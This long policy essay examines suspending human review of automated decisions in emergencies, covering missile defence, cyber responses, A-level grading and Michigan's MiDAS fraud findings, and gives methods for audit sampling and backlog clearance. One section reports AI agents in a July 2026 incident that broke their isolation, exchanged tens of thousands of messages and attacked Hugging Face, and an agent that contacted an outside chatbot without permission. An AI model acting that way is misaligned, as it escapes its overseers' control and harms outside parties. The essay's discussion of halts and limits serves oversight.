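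The larger number, even if right, doesn't prove that the checks were hasty. Suppose the software detected 200,000 targets in those 27 months, or about 245 a day. Checking each for 15 minutes would take about 61 hours of work a day, which eight analysts could do. A proper check may well take longer, and the targets surely didn't arrive evenly. But an army can assign dozens of analysts, so a staff shortage would be a poor excuse for 20-second checks. A better one would be that some targets move away before a longer check could finish.

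Individual disasters are also hard to interpret. A strike on a school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab killed an estimated 120 children, and the Pentagon announced an investigation. Until the investigators publish their findings, the strike isn't evidence for or against AI targeting. An army could settle much of the dispute by recording when an analyst opened each file, what evidence was on the screen, and how often analysts rejected the software's suggestions. If it had to keep the totals secret during the war, it could publish them afterward.

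People also make terrible mistakes without AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls authorising his platoon to fire in Afghanistan in 2009 after radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gunners all pointed to the same wrong place. Two US soldiers were wounded. Ramos thinks software might have helped by pointing out contradictions, but he still wants a person to decide in ground combat, where fighters hide among civilians. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in simpler settings, such as the open sea or high altitude. The distinction is useful, but the Patriot errors happened in the sky, so a simpler setting is not enough to prevent mistakes.

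### Automatic responses to cyberattacks

Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber systems, yet cyber defenders may have even less time than an air defence crew. *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018) reports that the NotPetya malware brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds in 2017. Nobody could have read the alerts in that time.

Cyber defence does have one great advantage, which is that many responses are easy to undo:

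| Automatic response | How to undo it | What a mistake may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate an office computer from the network | Reconnect it | A few hours of someone's work |
| Suspend a user's account | Restore it | The user can't work until then |
| Block an internet address | Remove the block | Lost messages or customers |
| Wipe a computer | Restore a backup, if one exists | Recent files and evidence of the attack |
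| Shut down machinery or medical equipment | Restart it, perhaps after an inspection | Injuries or damage that may be permanent |
| Attack the apparent source | Usually impossible | Harm to an innocent owner whose computer the attacker had taken over |

An organisation can reasonably let software do the first three without prior approval, as long as someone reviews them soon afterwards. The last three need a person's approval in almost every case. The same response can belong in different rows depending on the machine. Isolating a receptionist's computer is a nuisance, but isolating the one that shows a surgeon the patient's scans could be dangerous. A hospital should therefore classify its machines before an attack, because the software won't be able to distinguish them on its own.

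A response that is easy to reverse on one computer may also be very hard to reverse on a million. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. The crashes did not result from an automated decision, but a defence program that wrongly isolated every computer in a company could cause similar trouble, especially if the staff who had to reconnect them could no longer log in. Organisations should practise undoing a response on a large scale before they call it reversible.

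### Stopping the system: Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using other software. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

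The power to stop a system is of little use to someone who doesn't know what it is doing. A person who took 30 seconds over each message or file would need more than 580 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks, to read them all. Ten people could do it in a week and a half, but the attack lasted only from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI didn't establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

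*Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI then paused the training that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in another training run contacted an outside chatbot without permission. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI ended that run and announced a much wider pause for its most capable models. The Associated Press, however, linked the wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

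An organisation that can't check everything a system does can stop the system, as OpenAI's pauses show, instead of accepting unreviewed actions or trying to find an impossible number of reviewers. Pausing was expensive for the company, but nobody was relying on the training to save lives that week. The same is true of a search for benefit overpayments and most tests of new software. The choice is much harder for air defence, because stopping it during an attack lets the missiles through. The September incident came only weeks after OpenAI had restarted its largest run, which shows that a pause doesn't guarantee a repair.

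Someone must also have the authority to stop the system. *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the June memorandum bars companies from disabling AI models that the government has deployed. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association) describes an earlier clash between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

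An army has good reason not to let a supplier switch off its equipment during a battle. But the supplier may discover a fault first, because it sees how the same model behaves for other customers. A fair compromise would be to require the supplier to report serious faults immediately to an officer with the power to stop the system.

### What the earlier cases can teach

Some lessons from juries, loans and content moderation also apply to military and cyber agencies, which have to define which cases lose human review, record which mode the system was in, and check whether the reason for the suspension still exists. The Patriot crews of 2003 and the ministers who kept renewing trials without juries both had procedures for a danger that had become less common or had never appeared.

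The evidence on accuracy carries over much less well. Different judges and loan officers make different mistakes, while a single model can repeat the same mistake in every case. Suppose 100 people each decide one case, and each has a separate 5 per cent chance of being wrong. About five decisions will be wrong, and almost never more than 15. Now suppose one model decides all 100, with a 5 per cent chance of misunderstanding that type of case. It will usually get them all right, but one time in 20 it will get them all wrong. Both examples average five errors, but the model is far more likely to make enough errors at once to lose a whole squadron.

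People can also repeat errors if they follow the same bad instructions, as SBA loan officers did when their guide told them to approve applications that had failed an identity check. Once engineers find a model's repeated mistake, they can often correct it everywhere at once, which is much harder to do with 100 people.

Opponents adapt in all these fields, but removing people has different effects. Paramilitaries could no longer threaten jurors once the jury was gone, whereas removing human reviewers makes a defender more predictable, since the same software will respond to the same trick in the same way. A military attacker can also cause the suspension by sending so many cheap drones that the defenders have to use automatic mode. Fraudsters, by contrast, could not cause the pandemic that led the SBA to stop reading applications. Directive 3000.09 requires testers to assume "adaptive adversaries",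 but they can only test the tricks they think of.

The most important difference is that the decision may be impossible to correct afterwards. An appeal court can overturn a verdict, and Meta could restore the video from Al-Shifa hospital, but an appeal can't help a Tornado crew who have been killed. In 2003, the third aircraft's pilot could correct the decision only by bombing the radar. Safeguards on decisions that can kill people therefore have to work before those decisions take effect.

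### When waiting costs lives

The best argument for letting these systems act alone is that people also die while an operator hesitates. The formula for content moderation thresholds can be used to weigh these risks. Suppose a missile would kill 200 people in a barracks, while wrongly shooting at an aircraft would kill its crew of two. The system should then fire if the chance that the object is a missile is at least 2 ÷ (2 + 200), or about 1 per cent. If the missile is likely to land in a desert and would kill 0.2 people on average, the threshold rises to 2 ÷ (2 + 0.2), or about 91 per cent. The argument is therefore strongest for defending crowded places against an attack that is certainly under way.

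The Pentagon has put a version of this argument into official guidance. In a memo signed on 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

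The memo mostly covers buying and approving the weapons, and leaves the rules for using them unchanged. It sets a target of ten days for legal reviews, bans repeated safety reviews of the same system for the same use, and allows temporary approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. These changes could save weeks, which matters far more to a base with no counter-drone weapon than the ten seconds that removing an operator's check might save.

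The memo requires anyone who rejects a request to sign an explanation. If approvals don't need one, a busy official may approve a request just to avoid the paperwork.

One of three ways to act quickly without giving up human control entirely is advance authorisation, in which a commander decides before an attack what the system may shoot at, where and for how long. The commander has time to think the decision through, but it can be out of date when the system acts. Just Security gives the example of a drone attack on a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes before the launch. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it isn't clear whether the commander's approval covers each tank the drones can find. Advance authorisation also doesn't prevent misidentification. The crew that shot down the Tornado had permission to fire at anti-radar missiles,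 and believed they were doing so.

Narrow limits restrict what an automated system can do even when it is wrong. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to finish its attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. In 2003 commanders could have limited Patriots to firing at ballistic missiles unless someone confirmed the target by other means. This might have saved the Tornado, but it would have increased the risk from real anti-radar missiles. It might not have saved the navy fighter, because the Patriot system had mistaken it for a ballistic missile. Limits can also fail, as in the Hugging Face incident, where OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated but the isolation didn't hold. Engineers have to test whether a limit works against the system itself as well as against outsiders.

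Automatic halts stop a system, or make it ask a person, when something unexpected happens. OpenAI's isolated agents should not have exchanged any messages, so an alarm that could detect messages could have halted them at the first one, long before the 70,000th. Halts are harder to design when a large number of actions can be normal. A cyber defence program that stops after isolating 5 per cent of a company's computers will limit the damage from a false alarm, but it will stop too early if malware has infected half of them.

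A halt can also be partial. In the ten days between the two fatal Patriot shootings, a battery could have gone back to requiring approval with outside confirmation for anything that might be an aircraft, while still firing automatically at clear missile attacks. An opponent who learns what triggers a halt may try to cause one, so the fallback has to be safe enough to use during an attack. The fallback is easy for loans. The SBA's software could have stopped at the tenth application from one address and sent the rest to a person, and most honest applicants would have waited a few extra days.

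## Whether people accept decisions made without a human reviewer

Even an accurate system can fail because the public won't accept it. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, describes how Flint, Michigan, had a very effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city dropped the tool and went back to having people choose where to dig, although this found far fewer defective pipes. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues more generally that a public agency needs accuracy, but that accuracy alone won't make its decisions legitimate.

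An agency that plans to suspend human review should measure acceptance separately from errors. Most claims about public acceptance of Northern Ireland's trials without juries came from partisans, but researchers have run experiments on whether people accept automated decisions.

### Being heard, treated evenly and given reasons

Procedural justice researchers study how people judge the way an authority reached a decision, apart from whether they won. The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker ran the main early experiments in the 1970s. In one, students played a business game in which a teammate was accused of spying and then faced a mock trial. Some teams had a lawyer who argued only for them, while for others a single investigator presented the facts for both sides. Students with their own lawyer rated the trial as fairer, even when they lost.

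Later researchers, above all Tom Tyler, found that people also care whether officials treat everyone evenly and explain their decisions. Tyler links fair treatment to obeying the law afterwards. Huq notes that a 2017 review challenged the evidence for this link. One difficulty is that people who already respect the police may both obey the law and describe officers as fair, without either causing the other.

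*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) reports a more recent test, in which participants gave interviews, voted on proposals or did both. Their willingness to abide by a result depended less on whether they agreed with it than on whether it felt justified and transparent. One wanted "a sentence or two about why it didn't pass". Another admitted, "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy". An agency that surveys only successful applicants will therefore learn little about whether people consider its decisions legitimate.

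### Ratings of people, algorithms and both together

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) asked 4,250 Germans to rate official decisions on a seven-point fairness scale. The decisions concerned an asylum seeker who wanted to live closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a student applying for a master's course. Some participants saw a letter with an official's signature, and others saw one that said the decision was fully automated. The letters also differed in the kinds of reasons they gave.

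The table compares each version with an official's decision given without reasons. The figures come from the study's regressions, which account for differences between the three scenarios and between participants.

| Reason in the letter | Decision by an official | Automated decision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 | 0.58 |
| "Applicable regulations" | +0.40 | −0.28 | 0.68 |
| The general rule | +0.34 | −0.10 | 0.44 |
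| What would have changed the result | +0.74 | +0.53 | 0.21 |
| Why this person got this result | +0.82 | +0.64 | 0.19 |

People rated officials' decisions higher than automated ones in every row, but giving a reason specific to the case cut the gap by about two thirds. People rated an automated decision with such a reason well above an official's decision without one. The remaining gap was too small to detect for university admissions, but it was still between a quarter and just over a third of a point for daycare places, perhaps because people want a person to understand a family's circumstances.

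The second row shows that telling people an official had followed the "applicable regulations" raised the rating about half as much as giving a real reason did, even though it explains nothing. An agency could therefore improve its ratings without improving its explanations. The participants were also judging somebody else's case, and a parent who has just lost a daycare place may be harder to satisfy.

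*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) compared how fair people found human and AI judges, with and without a hearing, and with reasoning that was easy or hard to follow. People saw the AI judge as less fair, but a hearing and clear reasoning both narrowed the gap. The National Center for State Courts (2023), summarising the results for US courts, says a hearing may matter more than clear reasoning.

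Henning and Langenbach cite studies that found some people prefer algorithms to human decision-makers in traffic control, university admissions and law enforcement. The traffic study suggests that one reason is distrust of the human alternative, because Black Americans were more favourable to automated enforcement when the police force had few Black officers. Acceptance also depends on the task. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2018 US experiment in which people judged humans and algorithms about equally fair at scheduling work, but thought algorithms less fair at hiring and evaluating employees.

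People usually find an automated process more acceptable when a person is involved. In one experiment, participants rated algorithms with a lot of human involvement as the fairest, above people working without an algorithm, and rated full automation as the least fair. Suspending review replaces the highest-rated arrangement with the lowest-rated one, so an agency should expect some loss of acceptance unless it offers something in return.

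### Whether an emergency changes the ratings

An emergency might make people more willing to accept automation because they want quick results, or less willing because a mistake could do more harm. There seems to be no published experiment on people's attitudes to suspending human review of individual cases in an emergency. The closest study, *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026), surveyed 1,205 Germans in July and August 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had disrupted gas supplies.

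Participants read about choosing sites for wind turbines. An AI system proposed the sites in one version and a citizens' council did in the other, but officials had to approve them in both. Half the participants also read a quotation from the economics minister, who called energy a weapon and said Germany needed renewables to be secure.

Participants rated the AI version 0.23 points lower on a five-point scale for whether people like them could influence the process. The study detected no difference in how fair the process seemed, whether it would achieve its goals or whether participants accepted the result. The minister's warning did not detectably change any of these comparisons.

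This is weak evidence that emergencies don't matter. The estimate of how much the warning changed the gap in influence scores between the two versions had a statistical margin of about −0.20 to +0.25, so the study could have missed a change about as large as the gap itself. Participants were already living through an energy crisis, and even those who didn't see the quotation thought security played some part in the decision. The lower influence score may reflect the appeal of a citizens' council more than attitudes to AI. Because officials approved every site, the study can't show how people would react if nobody did.

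### England's A-level grades in 2020

England's exams regulator, Ofqual, unintentionally ran a much larger test of public acceptance with A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. On 18 March 2020 the education secretary cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic and said students would receive the grade they would most likely have achieved, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020).

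Teachers gave each student a grade and ranked the students in each subject. About 38 per cent of the teachers' grades were A or A*, compared with 25 per cent of exam grades in 2019. Teachers could have given higher grades without being dishonest. If ten students each have a 70 per cent chance of a B and would otherwise get a C, a teacher can reasonably predict a B for all ten, but only about seven will get it.

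Ofqual's answer was a statistical model that kept each school's results close to its past results. For large classes it ignored the teachers' grades and used only their rankings. It calculated the share of students who should get a particular grade or better:

share = *C* + *r* × (*Q* − *P*)

Here *C* is the share of the school's students who reached that grade in recent years. *Q* is the share of this year's students predicted to reach it from their results in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16, and *P* is the same prediction for the earlier students. *r* is the share of students with GCSE results on record, so the correction is smaller when some results are missing.

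Suppose 20 per cent of a school's history students usually get at least an A. Those earlier students' GCSE results predicted 25 per cent, and this year's students' results predict 30 per cent. If every student has GCSE results, the model sets this year's share at 20 + (30 − 25), or 25 per cent. In a class of 20, the top five in the ranking get an A or better. If the teacher had given eight students an A, the sixth, seventh and eighth drop to a B, however good their own work was.

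The model also did not account for whether a school was improving. Ofqual (2020) told schools that their past trends were too unstable to predict that year's results. This may have been right on average, but it disadvantaged a strong year group at a school that had only recently improved. Human Rights Watch's *Don't Fear the Machines, Fear the People Running Them* points out that the model's designers deliberately used the school's record, which had nothing to do with the individual student's ability.

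Classes of about five or fewer students kept their teachers' grades, those with up to about 15 got a mixture of teachers' and model grades, and larger ones got grades from the model alone. Past results predict very little for a small class because one student can change its results so much. In a class of four, a single extra A raises the share of As by 25 percentage points. In *Fairness in awarding*, published by FE News, Ofqual says that any statistical model is unreliable with very small numbers.

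This was statistically sound, but it let small classes keep their teachers' generous grades. Private schools have more small classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 2 points at state comprehensives. Two students with the same ability and equally generous teachers could get different grades because their classes differed in size, which is hard to present as equal treatment.

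### Four days in August

When students received their results on 13 August, the model had lowered 39 per cent of the teachers' grades and raised 2 per cent. Most of the lowered grades fell by one grade, but about 3.5 per cent of all grades fell by two or more.

Students had little chance to be heard. Only their school could appeal, and it could not do so by arguing that a student deserved a better grade. It had to show, for example, that someone had used the wrong data or that the school's past results were a poor guide to this year. Students could sit an exam in the autumn, but that was too late for most university courses starting that year. Two days before the results, the government promised to let schools appeal on the basis of mock exams. Ofqual published rules for this on 15 August and withdrew them within hours.

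Students protested in London and other cities, some chanting against the algorithm. On 17 August the government gave in. Each student received the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020).

The share of A and A* grades rose from about 28 per cent under the model to about 38 per cent. UCAS, the university admissions service, estimated that around 15,000 students who had missed their first-choice university now had the grades for it, but many of those places had gone to other people. The government lifted its limit on student numbers and paid for extra places in subjects such as medicine, and some universities asked students to wait a year. Grades rose again in 2021, when teachers set them without a model, and didn't return to near the 2019 level until 2023. Students who applied in those years found it harder to stand out.

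Nobody had read the applications in the SBA's batches, but here a teacher who knew the student had already judged each case, and the software overrode that judgement. Once the model had produced a grade, no one who knew the student could change it. An agency that lets software overrule its staff should expect the staff to object too, and a teacher's complaint is more persuasive than one from the student alone.

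Nobody can know whether the teachers' grades were more accurate than the model's, because no exams took place to check them against. The teachers' grades were almost certainly too high overall. Returning to them raised grades for hundreds of thousands of people and lowered them for nobody, so it would probably have been popular even if the model had been excellent. The protests are weaker evidence that people won't accept algorithms than that they won't accept losing something important because of other people's past results, with no real way to object.

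### Whether people should have a right to a human decision

Huq argues against a general right to a decision by a person, though the A-level affair seems to support one. He concentrates on decisions by the state. On tasks that people and machines can both do, he says, machines often make fewer errors, and adding a person can make the results worse. Studies found that accuracy fell when probation officers overrode a tool that predicts reoffending. In 2005 the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then almost doubled in some places.

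Huq also doubts that people always find a human decision more respectful. Someone applying for welfare may prefer a machine to a powerful stranger who asks about embarrassing problems and might take a dislike to them.

The most difficult case for Huq's argument is Catherine Taylor's. She is an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and she got help only when one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq takes her case seriously but thinks it could mislead, because a rule that helps one person may produce more errors overall. He would rather give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", from a system that at least has sound training data and meets normal industry standards.

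Huq's argument gives only limited support to suspending review in an emergency. He would keep machines away from decisions that involve moral judgement or for which past data are too scarce or misleading. In a crisis, data from normal times can easily mislead. He also suggests regular audits as one safeguard against trusting machines too much, but an overwhelmed agency may not have the staff to do them.

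Solove and Matsumi argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2023) that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that comparisons of human and machine error leave out. This is a good reason to keep people in charge of child custody decisions, but less clearly a reason to have them read every small loan application.

A stronger reply is that accuracy matters, but a person can add information the machine lacks. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in which child protection workers could see an algorithm's risk score when choosing which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 percent. The workers didn't just follow the score, and notes of their discussions suggest that it drew their attention to other useful information. In simulations, workers and algorithm together did better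 than the algorithm alone. However, the workers had time to discuss cases, so the result may not apply to reviewers who must decide many cases quickly.

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, defend a right to challenge an AI decision, modelled on due process. Limiting human review to people who object weakens Huq's point about added errors, as an invented example shows. A system refuses 10,000 people, 500 of them wrongly. Reviewers correct 60 per cent of the wrong refusals they see but also wrongly reverse 10 per cent of the right ones. If they review everyone, they correct 300 errors and create 950. If half of the wrongly refused people appeal but only 5 per cent of the others do, the reviewers see 725 cases, correct 150 errors and create about 48.

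Appeals thus make the same mediocre reviewers a net benefit instead of a net harm, because people who appeal are more likely to have a good case. But 350 wrong refusals remain, 250 of them because the applicants never appealed. An agency that relies on appeals has to make appealing easy, particularly for people who struggle with forms or don't expect officials to listen.

### Notice, reasons and appeals as substitutes

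Telling people that a machine decided their case can make the decision less acceptable to them. In Henning and Langenbach's experiment, people rated an unexplained decision more than half a point lower when the letter said it was automated. Agencies should still disclose the automation, even though this finding may tempt them not to. People can't ask for someone to read their file if they don't know that nobody has, and they may be much angrier if they find out later.

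There is better evidence for giving people reasons, provided the reasons concern their individual case. US law may require less. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, argues that an agency could justify an automated decision by explaining in general how the system works and showing that it works well. He compares this to a food inspector who must show that a thermometer is accurate but needn't explain how it works. An explanation that satisfies a court may still leave the applicant dissatisfied. In the German experiment, stating the general rule behind an automated decision raised fairness ratings by about 0.5 points, while giving a specific reason raised them by 1.2.

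The reason given for a decision also has to be the true one, and fairness ratings can't establish that. Software can write a plausible explanation that had no influence on the result. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for AI to draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals, which would cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign or revise each ruling, and the department would investigate any disagreement. Five minutes is hardly enough to check the draft against a hearing transcript, and the prospect of an investigation gives the referee a reason to sign. An applicant who received detailed reasons and a human signature might well rate the decision as fair, even though the review was little more than nominal.

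Appeals have a similar weakness. They can make a decision more acceptable without making it any more likely to be right, because people value being heard for its own sake. In 1990 the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley let some students comment on a work target before an experimenter set it, let others comment only afterwards, when their comments could not change it, and gave the rest no say. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who had no say.

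When an agency stops reviewing decisions before they take effect, appeals can restore much of the lost acceptance, but only if people can use them in time. Students with a university place at stake needed an answer within weeks, and Facebook's users couldn't use the appeals it had closed. Before suspending review, an agency should set a deadline for answering appeals that is early enough to prevent permanent harm, and keep enough reviewers to meet it. Publishing how often appeals succeed is a useful check, because applicants who feel heard still can't tell whether reviewers ever change decisions.

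## Checking for errors, restoring review and correcting past decisions

While human review is suspended, an agency can see what its software decides but not how often those decisions are wrong. Appeals are a poor measure of the error rate, as YouTube's figures showed. The agency needs an audit sample, a random selection of decisions that people examine in full.

### How many decisions to check

The size of the sample depends mainly on how precise the estimate has to be. For an expected error rate *p* and a margin *m*, at 95 per cent confidence, the agency needs:

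sample size = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²

The 1.96 comes from the normal curve and means that about 95 of every 100 random samples will give an estimate within the margin. If the agency expects 5 per cent of decisions to be wrong and wants to be within one percentage point, it needs to check 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.0001, or about 1,825 cases. At 15 minutes each, this would take 12 people a week.

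Halving the margin of error to half a percentage point takes four times as many cases, about 7,300. The total number of decisions hardly matters unless it is small, so an agency that made ten million decisions needs about the same sample as one that made 100,000. But to measure the error rate this precisely within a group, such as refusals or decisions from one region, the agency needs a separate sample of that size from that group.

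A computer should pick the cases to check at random after the software has decided them, so that nobody can steer the choice. Reviewers should reach their own decision before they see the software's, because they may otherwise go along with it. Some errors don't show in the file. An application in a stolen name can look perfect, so staff should phone some applicants and treat the fraud they find as a minimum estimate of the total.

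A sample of 1,825 decisions will probably miss rare, serious errors. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 decisions wrongly cut off somebody's whole income. The sample would have an 83 per cent chance of containing none of them. The agency would have to read about 26,000 files to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one.

The agency can read far fewer decisions for the same chance if it checks only those where such errors are possible. If only 2,000 of the 100,000 decisions cut off a whole income, reading about 520 of those gives the same 95 per cent chance. Reading all 2,000 would take about 500 hours, not much more than the random sample. The agency should report these results separately, because mixing them into the random sample would distort the overall error rate.

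### The error rate that ends the suspension

The order that suspends review should state the error rate at which the suspension ends. If managers choose that rate after seeing the results, they can set it just above the observed rate and keep the suspension in place.

The break-even calculation gives a starting point for setting a ceiling on the error rate. In the earlier invented example, an error costs £1,000, waiting for a reviewer costs the applicant £20, and reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors but wrongly change 1 per cent of correct decisions. With those figures, review is worth the wait once the system gets more than about 4.9 per cent of cases wrong, so 5 per cent would be a sensible ceiling.

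A sample's error rate can fall on the wrong side of the ceiling by chance, so the order also has to specify whether the agency may continue when the result is uncertain. In a sample of 1,825, 5 per cent is about 91 errors. If the agency has to show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 5 per cent, it can continue only if it finds 74 errors or fewer. If it may continue until the sample shows that the rate is above 5 per cent, it can continue with up to 111 errors.

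The stricter rule seems right for decisions that can seriously hurt people, because the agency chose to stop checking and holds the files. But a system whose true error rate is 4 per cent, which is below the ceiling, would fail the test about four times in ten. The agency can reduce these false alarms by reading a larger sample.

The suspension should also end if staff don't complete the audit, because otherwise the agencies in the most trouble would escape the check. It should end when the emergency does, even if the error rate is low. A low rate may be a good argument for permanent automation, but the agency can make that argument through the ordinary process.

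### Bringing review back

Before a suspension starts, the agency should record every threshold so that nobody can dispute the normal settings later. Restoring thresholds takes seconds, yet Meta still hadn't restored its own nine weeks after the Hamas attack of October 2023. The agency does need reviewers in place before it restores them, so it may have to raise them in steps as staff return.

Engineers should also check that a confidence score of 95 still corresponds to the same accuracy as before the emergency. If they retrained the model during the emergency on its own unreviewed decisions, its scores may have risen without any improvement in accuracy.

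An agency that restores its checks slowly may have few cases left to check by the time they are back, as happened with the SBA's loans. The first reviewers to return should take the cases where a mistake does the most harm and is hardest to reverse. The agency should also reserve some review time for the oldest low-risk cases, which would otherwise keep waiting.

The time it takes to clear a backlog depends on the spare capacity, not the total:

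weeks to clear = backlog ÷ (cases finished per week − new cases per week)

Suppose 30,000 cases are waiting for review, 4,000 new ones arrive each week, and reviewers can finish 5,000 a week. The backlog shrinks by only 1,000 cases a week, so clearing it takes 30 weeks. If the agency increases capacity by a fifth, to 6,000 cases a week, clearing it takes 15 weeks. A plan that divides the 30,000 waiting cases by the original capacity of 5,000 gives six weeks, which is far too low because it leaves out new cases.

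Review capacity rarely returns all at once. If reviewers can finish only 3,000 cases in the first week, and 500 more each week until they reach 5,000 a week, the backlog grows to 31,500 before it starts to fall and takes 35 weeks to clear. To keep the backlog short, an agency should start recalling reviewers before the suspension ends.

### What Michigan found when it looked again

Restoring review protects new applicants but does not help people already harmed by the software's errors. Michigan's unemployment agency had to deal with tens of thousands of such cases. In October 2013 it began using MiDAS, a $47 million computer system, to look for fraud in benefit claims as part of its normal work, not as an emergency measure. For almost two years, the agency let the system make many of the fraud findings by itself.

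The accused faced penalties, had wages seized and lost tax refunds (Associated Press, 2017). State law set penalties at 400 per cent, according to an earlier Associated Press report (2017), so someone accused over a $1,000 overpayment could owe $5,000 including repayment.

After pressure from lawyers, journalists and a congressman, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed the fraud cases that nobody had appealed. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results.

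| Who made the original finding | Cases re-examined | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, the agency reversed about 44,000 cases, or 70 per cent. The better-known figure of 93 per cent comes from its first batch of 22,427 cases, described in FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). If the 40,195 computer-only cases include that batch, the agency reversed about 75 per cent of the rest.

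The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received too much money but hadn't intended to commit fraud. MiDAS may therefore have been fairly good at finding overpayments but very bad at judging intent, which a computer can hardly infer from wage records. The agency was reviewing its own decisions, though it had little reason to exaggerate its mistakes.

The agency may have sent stronger cases to investigators, so the lower rate in the second row doesn't prove that they halved the errors. Even so, the investigators were wrong almost half the time, which suggests that many either deferred to the computer or lacked the facts.

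An audit sample would have revealed the errors in the computer-only findings almost immediately. With 85 per cent of the findings wrong, a random sample of 20 files would have contained about 17 errors. Reading those files in the first month would have taken five hours and could have prevented most of the damage. The agency did not finish its re-examination until August 2017, two years after the period it covered.

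### Which decisions to reopen

The second round of Michigan's re-examination shows how slow this work can be. In May 2017 the agency had reviewed about half of 28,000 cases, according to FOX 17's *Michigan reviews, overturns more unemployment fraud cases* (2017). It finished the rest by 11 August, at roughly 1,000 cases a week. At that pace, an agency with 200,000 unreviewed decisions would need almost four years, so most agencies will have to choose which decisions to re-examine.

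The audit sample can guide the choice, because it shows which classes of decision went wrong most often. Suppose rereading a file costs £10, and the other costs and error rates are the same as before. Rereading is then worthwhile for any class with more than about 3.3 per cent of decisions wrong. If a correction comes so late that it can repair only half the harm, the threshold rises to about 6.5 per cent. Because delay reduces the benefit of reopening decisions, an agency should begin with the harms that are still growing, such as seized wages.

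The agency should give refusals and penalties priority over mistaken approvals. Someone who received money in good faith has probably spent it, and reopening the case may do more harm than the original error. The agency should reopen an approval if there is evidence of fraud or the sum is large, and a person should make that decision.

Michigan did almost the opposite. A state lawyer disclosed in court that the agency had also used MiDAS to search claims going back another six years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press report. The claimants' lawyer worried that some of these people might have no remedy. An agency should therefore choose which cases to reopen by the date of the software's decision, not the date the person first applied.

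### Who has to act

The strongest evidence against relying on the people affected to challenge wrong decisions also comes from Michigan. Appeals had resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from those two years, while nobody appealed the other 62,784. If the state had corrected only the appealed cases, it would have left about 44,000 wrong findings in place.

People fail to appeal for many reasons. For example, someone who was overpaid may assume that the accusation of fraud is also correct. So the agency should reopen cases without waiting for a request. It should write to everyone whose refusal or penalty went unreviewed, explain that no person examined the case, and say what will happen next. The letter should ask only for information the agency doesn't already have.

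The agency also has to tell anyone who acted on the mistake, because correcting its own records does not by itself stop a prosecution. In a case like Michigan's, that could mean telling an employer who is deducting wages, a tax office that is holding back a refund, and a prosecutor. Michigan dropped criminal charges against 186 people in July 2017.

### Repairing what can't be undone

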